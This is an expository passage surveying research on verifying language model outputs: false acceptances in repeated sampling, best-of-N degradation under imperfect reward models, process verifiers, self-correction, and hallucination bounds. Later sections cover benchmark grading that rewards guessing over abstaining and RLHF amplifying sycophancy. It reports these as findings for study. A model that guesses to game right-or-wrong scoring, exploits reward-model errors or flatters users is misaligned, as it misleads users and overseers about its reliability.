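| Draws allowed | Accepts a correct answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing | Accepts a correct answer if b = 0 |
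|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.8% | 88.4% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 38.9% | 54.0% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 14.2% | 77.3% | 8.5% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 15.5% | 84.5% | almost 0% | 83.7% |

With five draws, the two verifiers deliver correct answers at similar rates, because the main obstacle is that the generator rarely produces one. With a hundred draws, the main obstacle is false acceptances. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that this pattern is general. False acceptances reduce the chance of a correct answer by at most b times the number of draws, so the loss is small when the budget is small, but at large budgets the chance of a correct answer levels off.

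*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated checks of one answer are not independent. For example, a set of software tests that misses a bug the first time will usually miss it again. If the verifier's errors were independent, checking each answer twice and accepting only those that passed both times would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct at p = 0.02 from 16 to 62 per cent.

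When questions vary in difficulty, more draws can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a generator is given 50 easy questions with p = 0.8 and 50 hard ones with p = 0.02. With one draw per question, the verifier accepts about 43 answers, and 86 per cent of them are correct. With a hundred draws per question, it accepts an answer to every question, but only 56 per cent are correct. The extra draws add about 20 correct answers and 38 wrong ones, and most of the wrong ones are to hard questions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect when selecting mathematical solutions as training examples.

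Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on two sets of small programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests for each task as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the standard of correctness. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers from a list. One solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but still passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

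Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, so drawing more samples could not have closed the gap. The models date from 2024, but the argument applies to any pair in which one model's passing programs are correct less often than the other's unchecked programs.

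Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. The limit arises because early acceptances come mostly from easy questions and later ones from hard questions. With a single question, more attempts are always better if its accepted answers do more good than harm on average, and otherwise the best number is zero. In the example with 100 questions, one draw per question would be best at the same ratio of harm to benefit.

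### Choosing the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no. In best-of-N sampling, the generator produces N answers and the system returns the one that scores highest under a reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers. Increasing N can make the returned answers worse.

Suppose a reward model scores a generator's answers. Of these answers, 20 per cent are correct and score 0.9, one in a thousand is wrong but scores 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. The reward model looks very accurate, with an average squared error of only 0.003. Best-of-N is right 20 per cent of the time with one sample, 88 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with thirty. But it is right only 37 per cent of the time with a thousand samples, and almost never with ten thousand, because an overrated wrong answer is then nearly certain to appear.

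Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can decline in this way, and they observed the decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also prove a limit for every method that uses an imperfect reward model. If its average squared error on the generator's answers is ε², then in the worst case the method's expected reward falls short of that of a better policy by at least

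$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where C measures how rarely the generator produces the better policy's answers. If the better policy gives only correct answers, in the generator's own proportions, C is 1/p. With p = 0.02 and ε² = 0.003, the shortfall is about 0.10, or ten percentage points of accuracy. The same small error therefore does more harm on hard questions.

They address this by penalising the system for departing too far from the generator's own probabilities, so that a very rare answer can't dominate the output however high its score. They prove that the resulting algorithm does not get worse as N grows. In the example, a simple threshold would have a similar effect. A system that returned the first answer scoring at least 0.9 would be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

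When a verifier gives scores, drawing more samples can make a stricter threshold practical, which raises accuracy if the best-scoring answers are also the most reliable. The experiments and proofs in *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner and colleagues, 2026) favour thresholds over best-of-N for a fixed amount of computation. As computation grows without limit, the threshold becomes extremely strict and the two methods converge to the same accuracy. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with many samples generally can't be predicted from results with few. In the example above, accuracy rises steadily up to twenty samples, with no sign that it will later collapse.

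### Checking unfinished answers

If a verifier can only check complete answers, the generator may waste a lot of work finishing answers that went wrong early. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies process verifiers, which determine whether an unfinished string can still be completed to a valid one. It measures efficiency by how many times the generator has to produce a token.

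Suppose the generator produces strings of D random bits and the only valid string consists entirely of zeros. If the verifier checks only complete strings, finding the valid string takes D·2ᴰ calls to the generator on average. With a perfect process verifier, the generator can redraw each bit until it gets a zero, which takes 2D calls on average. For strings of 20 bits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

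The saving depends on what the process verifier can detect. In Botta and colleagues' Theorem 1, the generator chooses all but the last bit at random. It then adds a last bit that makes the number of ones odd, unless the earlier bits match a secret string, in which case it makes the number even. The task is to output a string with an even number of ones that this generator can produce. Only one such string exists, and finding it takes on the order of 2ᴰ calls. A process verifier as Botta and colleagues define it would not help, although they present the theorem as a case for verifiers. It would approve every unfinished string, because each can be completed to one with an even number of ones. To help, it would also have to consider which completions the generator can produce.

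Theorem 2 uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose items whose weights add up to a given total. Checking whether a finished choice meets the total is easy, but finding one that does is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to solve every case quickly. A perfect process verifier would make the search easy, since the generator could choose one item at a time and never reach a dead end. But the verifier would have to solve the hard problem itself to give its answers.

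Process verifiers can also distort how often each valid output appears. Suppose a generator produces all three-bit strings equally often, and every string is valid except 111. The verifier approves every unfinished string and intervenes only after the generator has written 11, when it forces the last bit to be 0. The string 110 therefore appears a quarter of the time and each of the other six valid strings an eighth of the time. This matters to a user who wants a representative range of outputs, but not to one who needs a single working program.

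Botta and colleagues trained process verifiers and let the generator erase its last few tokens when the verifier detected an error. In one task, a small language model had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed correctly. They trained the verifier on the model's hidden states, using only 792 labelled strings. On 10,000 new prompts of a kind rare in the model's training data, using the verifier reduced errors from about 462 to 200. When the model already avoided improbable tokens, errors fell less, from 240 to about 179.

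They also used CodeLlama, a language model for programming, to write test cases for a simple Python function. The share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0 to 71.4 per cent, a gain only slightly larger than its standard error. With a perfect verifier, the share was 71.9 per cent, so the generator was the main remaining limit.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses verifiers that learn from feedback to check chains of reasoning. For some classes of verifier, once the permitted number of false acceptances falls below a critical level, the number of false rejections has no limit. But a learned verifier with suitable guarantees on both kinds of error can turn a collection of weak generators into a reliable one.

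### How small errors build up

A verifier that checks every token has many chances to make an error. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study verifiers that estimate the value of an unfinished text. When outputs are either valid or invalid, this value is the probability that the generator would complete the text validly. If the estimates are exact, the system can choose each token in proportion to the generator's usual probability for it times the value of the resulting text. It then produces only valid outputs, with the same relative probabilities they had under the generator, which removes the distortion in the three-bit example.

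Small errors in the verifier's values can distort the distribution of outputs. Suppose the generator writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is valid if it does not contain c. Valid outputs should contain a and b equally often. If the verifier overrates every text that ends in a by 10 per cent, all the outputs are still valid, but the system chooses a about 52.4 per cent of the time. For strings of 100 letters, the total variation distance between the actual and the intended distribution is about 0.19. It rises to 0.55 for 1,000 letters and 0.98 for 10,000, where the two distributions barely overlap.

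A verifier whose scores lag by one token can be useless to this method. Its score for a new token doesn't depend on that token, so it doesn't help the system choose one. But the score shows whether the previous token was a good choice, which would help if the system could go back and change it.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm called VGB, which treats generation as a random walk on a tree. The root is the empty text, each branch adds a token, and the leaves are complete outputs. At each step the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring text, with these relative weights:

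- For a longer text, the weight is the usual probability of the added token times the estimated value of the longer text.
- For the text with the last token erased, the weight is the estimated value of the current text.

The walk's behaviour at the leaves explains why errors in the estimates need not build up. With these weights, the walk crosses the connection between two neighbouring texts equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the longer text's probability under the generator times its estimated value. A leaf has only one connection, so in the long run the time the walk spends there depends only on that output's probability under the generator and its value. If the verifier is exact for complete outputs, the leaves therefore appear in the right proportions, even though the estimates for unfinished texts are wrong.

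The accuracy of those estimates does affect how long the walk takes. If each is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, Theorem 4.1 guarantees that the walk comes close to its long-run behaviour after on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the length of the output. The walk may then be at an unfinished text, so the algorithm may have to run on the order of H times, for a total of about H³ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a modification that reduces this to H². For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is still a million steps, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary generator.

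The guarantee also requires an exact check of the finished output. Without one, the algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach the right distribution, and backtracking does not correct a verifier that accepts wrong final answers. Theorem 4.2 covers this case and assumes only that the estimates are accurate on average. It guarantees that most outputs that should appear still do with reasonable probability, but the bound on the number of steps grows as H⁵.

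In another experiment on writing Python test cases, using the small language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B, VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better than the method that never goes back, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. About 37 per cent of outputs were distinct with both methods. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits in their experiments mostly required more computation.

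### What a model's own judgement can add

A verifier adds information only if its answers depend on something the generator does not already have. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) shows that even a perfect proof checker may add none when the generator should produce all the valuable theorems, not just any valid ones. If two candidate sets of valuable theorems belong to the same set of valid statements, the checker gives the same answers whichever candidate is right. Angluin's condition therefore still determines when a generator with a checker can achieve full breadth.

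A model that judges its own answers has the same problem with facts. On the missing-number list, it bases both its outputs and its judgment of an unseen number on the same sample, so that judgment is the same whether or not the number is valid. Kalavasis and colleagues' impossibility theorem for generation with breadth also covers models that check their own drafts, because the check is part of the program.

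But models make many errors even when they have all the information they need. For example, a model may multiply two numbers incorrectly. More computation can correct such an error, just as a person can correct a sum by going over it again.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives an account of this kind of gain, which it calls sharpening. A model rates its own responses with a self-reward, such as the probability it assigns to each one, and then shifts its output towards the highest-rated ones. This improves its answers if better responses get higher self-rewards. In that case, the model has what the paper calls "hidden knowledge", which its ordinary outputs do not fully reveal.

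Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives each of twenty wrong answers 3 per cent of the time. Sharpening the model so that it always gives its most probable answer would make it right every time, without teaching it any new fact. But if a model gives a wrong birth date 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, sharpening makes it wrong every time.

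A model can easily compute the probability of any one response, but finding the most probable response can be hard. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's responses begin with A and 40 per cent with B. Ten continuations are equally likely after A, but only one is possible after B. A model that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A and produces a response with a probability of 6 per cent, missing the one with 40 per cent. Systems can search for better responses when they answer a question, or developers can train the model on responses it scores highly so that it no longer needs to search.

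*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) estimates the most that a system could gain by choosing better among the same K answers to each question. It takes the share of questions for which at least one answer is correct and subtracts the share for which the system selects a correct one. If these are 90 and 60 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in a hundred attempts, but it cannot identify it by judging its own answers.

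### Self-correction in experiments

Experiments on intrinsic self-correction ask a model to criticise and revise its answer without any outside signal. A simple calculation shows why this can do harm. If the model was right with probability p, spoils a share h of its correct answers and repairs a share g of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

$$p(1-h)+(1-p)g.$$

Suppose a model spoils 10 per cent of its correct answers when it revises them, and repairs 20 per cent of its wrong ones. If its accuracy starts at 20 per cent, revision raises it to 34 per cent. If it starts at 80 per cent, revision lowers it to 76 per cent, because the model has more correct answers to spoil. If an outside check sends back only wrong answers, the model spoils no correct ones (h = 0), so its accuracy can't fall.

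Experiments that include such a check therefore reveal little about whether a model can find its own mistakes. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that in 2023, when researchers removed outside feedback, language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) still describes self-critique without outside signals as brittle and mostly useful for large models that already reason well. It proposes that a model first write an abstract description of the task to guide its revisions. Smaller models can use descriptions written by larger ones.

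Later results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared intrinsic methods with methods that use outside resources, across several models and datasets. Both improved results significantly, particularly on complex tasks, and the gains from outside resources were more stable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that the effect depends on the task, which would help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some dependence on the task is expected from the distinction between slips and missing facts, but tasks also differ in how often a model is right at first, which changes the balance between g and h.

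*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance converges over several rounds of self-correction on a range of tasks, and attributes this to a fall in the model's uncertainty. This fits the sharpening account, but a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer, as in the birth date example.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that only imitate expert solutions with methods that obtain grades for the model's own attempts. It proves that a simple method with grades can outperform any method without them by a margin that grows as √H, where H is the amount of computation allowed per answer, so quadrupling H would double the margin.

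Newer reasoning models do much of their checking within a single response, without being asked to revise. As they write out intermediate steps, they may notice a mistake and change their approach before giving a final answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this ability by inserting errors into models' reasoning. Even models without special training in reasoning often recovered. Some acknowledged the error, while others continued correctly without mentioning it. Inserted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own, since the model might never have made them itself. Controlled comparisons of self-correction with and without outside signals do not yet appear to cover the leading reasoning models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the older models' weakness remains.

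## Graded answers that reward guessing

Even a grader who never makes a mistake can encourage a model to hallucinate. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Under this rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who pick models by score will tend to pick one that guesses.

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions helpfully and truthfully. Pretraining leads to false statements at a rate that learning theory can partly predict, and grading affects how many of these errors remain after post-training.

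### Calibration and facts that appear once

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a similar property for models that generate statements. A model is calibrated if, for every group of statements that it produces with the same probability, that probability equals the statements' average probability in real text.

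A calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that together they make up 10 per cent of its output. Only 100 of them are true, but each of those has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in real text, so the group also makes up 10 per cent of real text. The model is calibrated on this group, but 90 per cent of the statements it produces from it are false.

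A calibrated model can produce falsehoods about facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. If the training sample lacks such a fact, the model can't distinguish it from the many false alternatives. To be calibrated, it must still give unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as unseen facts have in real text, and most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

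Alan Turing estimated the total probability of unseen facts as the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. This works because an example removed at random is new to the rest of the sample only if its fact appeared nowhere else. The share of single appearances therefore indicates how often a fresh example would be new.

Let m be this share, n the number of training examples, F the set of true statements and H the set of false ones. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99 per cent,

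$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ m-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Miscalibration is how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes, roughly, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose there are a million training examples, of which 200,000 are facts that appear once, and a million false statements for every true one. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19.3 per cent.

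The bound depends on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears nowhere else. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunch posts it generates. The titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so the bound does not predict that models will invent them. Models have often done so anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

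The theorem gives only a lower limit on a calibrated model's hallucination rate, though *Innovation* (2026) describes the rate as roughly equal to the probability of the unseen facts. A model that gives every statement the same probability is calibrated, yet nearly everything it produces is false.

In experiments for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced hallucination by deliberately making models miscalibrated, concentrating probability on well-learned facts. But the strength of the relationship between miscalibration and hallucination varied so much between models and datasets that they treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

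### From generating statements to classifying them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to errors of every kind by comparing generation with a simpler task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier decides whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from real text, which is assumed to contain no errors. The other half are picked at random from E, the set of all plausible false statements.

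Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. It computes the probability with which it would produce the statement, and answers "valid" if this is above 1/|E| and "invalid" otherwise. Let err be the probability that the model's output is false, err_iiv the share of test statements that it misclassifies, and V the set of valid statements. Then

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

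The term δ measures miscalibration at a single cutoff, 1/|E|. It is the difference between the share of statements above this cutoff in the model's output and their share in real text.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. A false statement above the cutoff has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate.

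The other kind is true statements below the cutoff. If they make up a share b of real text, they add b/2 to the misclassification rate. When δ is zero, statements below the cutoff also make up a share b of the model's output. True statements below the cutoff make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the cutoff must be false.

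Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The probability of each of these statements is just below the cutoff, so the model classifies them all as invalid, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 are a fifth of the true statements in the test and a tenth of the whole test. The correction |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3 per cent, and δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 19.7 per cent, and the actual rate is 19.9 per cent.

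Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose statements above the cutoff make up 80 per cent of real text but only 70 per cent of the model's output. Raising the probabilities of those statements by the same factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would make the training text more probable. A flexible model that has finished training should not have such an easy improvement left.

The inequality connects hallucination to familiar causes of misclassification, such as a model that represents its subject poorly. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same phrase beginning with "He". If the two openings are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model is wrong at least half the time. Many newer models have trouble counting letters because they process text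 in chunks of several letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and counted one D.

Facts without a pattern are another cause. For these, the inequality leads to a new version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that includes questions and abstentions. Each question has one right answer, and the training data may contain either that answer or "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once, and suppose every question has at least k wrong answers. With probability at least 99 per cent,

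$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{k}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta .$$

For birthdays, k is 364. If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the bound is 18.0 per cent with 100 million examples but only 7.7 per cent with 1 million. The older bound is uninformative here because its correction for the ratio of true to false statements would be 300/364, or about 82 per cent, which is larger than s.

Adding abstentions to the corpus does not remove these errors. A model fitted to such a corpus learns how often people answer a question, which may have little to do with whether it has learned the answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It abstains exactly as often as people do in real text, and otherwise guesses a random date for anyone whose birthday it has not seen.

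### How right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know" about the 200 birthdays it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday scores better than abstaining, by 1/365 of a point on average.

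Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20 per cent chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 30. The first abstains on those 30 and scores 70 with no errors. The second guesses and scores 76 on average, with 24 errors, so it ranks higher on accuracy.

A similar pattern appeared on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini but had an error rate of more than three-quarters. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

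The 2025 paper also examines ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an abstention could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

The case against these benchmarks is based on incentives rather than on an experiment in which developers trained the same model under two grading rules, so it gives no estimate of how much hallucination the benchmarks cause.

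### A stated price for errors

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns

$$p-(1-p)L$$

on average, which is more than zero only if p is above L/(1 + L). To make it worth answering only when the chance of being right is above some threshold t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t).

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the 2026 paper.) A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it should abstain. The table gives the average score for answering.

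| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, the model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would earn an average of 0.6 points by answering and 0.75 by abstaining.

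Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE entrance exam uses or has used them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this rule. Hallucination tests already exist, but a model that abstains would still score lower on all the other benchmarks.

If the examiner does not state the penalty, no single model is best, because higher penalties favor more cautious models. If the question states the penalty, the best policy at every threshold t is to answer only when the chance of being right is above t. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". An examiner can test it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at several thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

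The 2026 paper examines how grading rules would affect developers' willingness to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. The table shows the results when the questions state no penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point due to rounding.

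| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. Each model would therefore rank lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy and higher on one that subtracts a point for every error.

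Stating the penalty also changed how the models behaved. When the questions stated a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues report that the check improved scores at every stated penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. That result shows that a second attempt can raise accuracy slightly, but it does not show that abstaining improves scores when the penalty is zero.

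### Whether calibration must survive post-training

In Kalai and Vempala's sense of calibration, developers often have to choose between calibration and truth. Suppose the model with 800 known birthdays says "I don't know" whenever it would have invented one of the other 200. It now makes no errors. Statements above the cutoff make up all of its output but only 80 per cent of real text, so δ is 0.2 and the lower bound on errors disappears.

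The model no longer reproduces how often statements occur in real text, but this loss need not matter to a user, such as someone asking for a birthday. Users need the model's confidence in an answer to match its chance of being right. A model can have this second kind of calibration while abstaining from guessing, and the threshold rule depends on that calibration.

Post-training may also damage the second kind of calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala present this as an example of the trade-off their model suggests, though they note that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration. A model that loses the second kind will also be worse at deciding when to abstain.

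OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. The paper gives the example of a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". The argument is correct, but such a program lacks breadth, so the example does not conflict with the impossibility theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues.

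### What abstention costs

An abstention doesn't supply the missing fact, so the threshold's value depends on which answers the model withholds. With the consistency check, GPT-5 withheld about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 3 Pro withheld about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so a wrong answer would have to do more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

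A penalty also cannot prevent errors the model is confident about. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can give wrong answers by repeating common misconceptions as well as by guessing. A model that is 95 per cent confident in a misconception should, by its own estimate, answer at every threshold in the table above.

The same paper notes that automatic graders can reject a valid answer that is missing from their list of accepted forms. Penalties magnify the effect of such mistakes. At a threshold of 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, a model that always answers correctly but has 10 per cent of its answers wrongly rejected averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points per question, the same as abstaining throughout.

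Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model that follows stated penalties well may still guess more or less often than an ordinary user wants. A single penalty also treats all errors alike, though a false weight limit for a lift is far more dangerous than an invented meaning for an acronym. The three categories of right, wrong and abstaining exclude hedged answers such as "I would guess". Long answers raise a similar problem, because a biography with one false detail counts as an error, just like one with twenty.

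### Whether feedback can teach validity

The inequality linking generation to classification shows that a calibrated model with few false outputs is also a good classifier. It does not show that a good classifier can be learned from labelled statements and then used to filter the model's output. Training one would also require a source of labels. Truthful text does not contain them, and the theorem of Wu and colleagues shows that a proper learner cannot always do without them.

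How much the labels help depends on the kind of fact. Labels on misspelled words help a classifier recognise other misspellings. The label "Jago Pere was not born on 21 August" rules out one of 365 dates for one person and gives no information about anyone else's birthday. A learner that asked about dates one at a time would need about 183 queries on average to find a single birthday, whereas a reference book could supply it at once.

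Learning when to abstain may be easier than learning the right date. The model only has to estimate how often answers like its own are right, and that can follow a pattern even when birthdays do not. For example, its answers about rarely mentioned people may usually be wrong. Grades on thousands of other questions can reveal such a pattern. The probes of Obeso and colleagues suggest that useful patterns exist, but other detectors failed on unfamiliar datasets, so developers can't count on finding such patterns everywhere.

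### Benchmarks and laboratories since 2025

By 2026, some laboratories had begun to distinguish errors from abstentions in their documents. The December 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it does not specify how confident a model should be before it answers.

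Kalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report released with the model in 2026. It uses a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 per cent. They consider this arguably better than a threshold of zero but not suitable for every purpose. Accuracy remained a common headline figure, and they give as an example the SimpleQA result in Google's late-2025 announcement of Gemini 3.

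Some newer benchmarks report errors separately. The website Live in the Future gives results from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the company Artificial Analysis, for three models from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each answered about 57 per cent of the questions correctly, but their "hallucination rates" were 86, 36 and 50 per cent. This rate cannot be a share of all questions, since 57 and 86 add up to more than 100. If it is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all questions and Claude Opus 4.7 to about 15 per cent, although a ranking by accuracy would treat the two models as equals.

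This is still the kind of separate test that Kalai and colleagues consider insufficient. In their 2026 paper, they again report that the vast majority of popular evaluations use right-or-wrong grading, and they propose versions of existing benchmarks with stated penalties.

Developers who use a model can try to discourage guessing without waiting for benchmarks to change. *I-CALM* (2026) studies prompts that state the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions to a deployed model, without access to its internal workings. Training can also reward abstention, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

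## Training language models against outside fact checks

Fact checks affect a model most directly when developers train it on the results. In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, something outside the model scores the answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, can come from people, documents or another program. Recent experiments show that this training can greatly reduce hallucination and that a badly chosen reward can increase it.

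### From a verdict to an update

The training program repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A checker compares each answer with a reference answer, with retrieved documents or with its own idea of a good answer.
3. A rule turns the checker's verdict into a number, such as 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
4. The program raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

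A common method for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones has an average reward of −0.5. The correct answer is 1.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it, and these differences set the direction and size of the update. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

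People are too slow to judge every answer during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They collect the training data by asking raters to choose the better of two answers to each of many prompts. In the most common version, if one answer's reward is one point higher than the other's, the model predicts that a rater will prefer it about 73 per cent of the time.

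Most methods also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their values before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the ideal solution to this problem to study what training does. If π₀(y) is the original probability of the answer y to some prompt and r(y) is its reward, the new probability is

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},$$

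where β is the strength of the training and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities.

Sampling a language model's outputs and checking them resembles the validity queries in the 2018 algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues, which also draws outputs from the current model, submits them for a validity check and refits the model. No user sees these outputs during training, so wrong ones do no harm at that stage. In other respects the training matches the formal models less closely, and how closely depends on the source of the verdicts.

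| Source of the reward | Nearest formal kind of feedback | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
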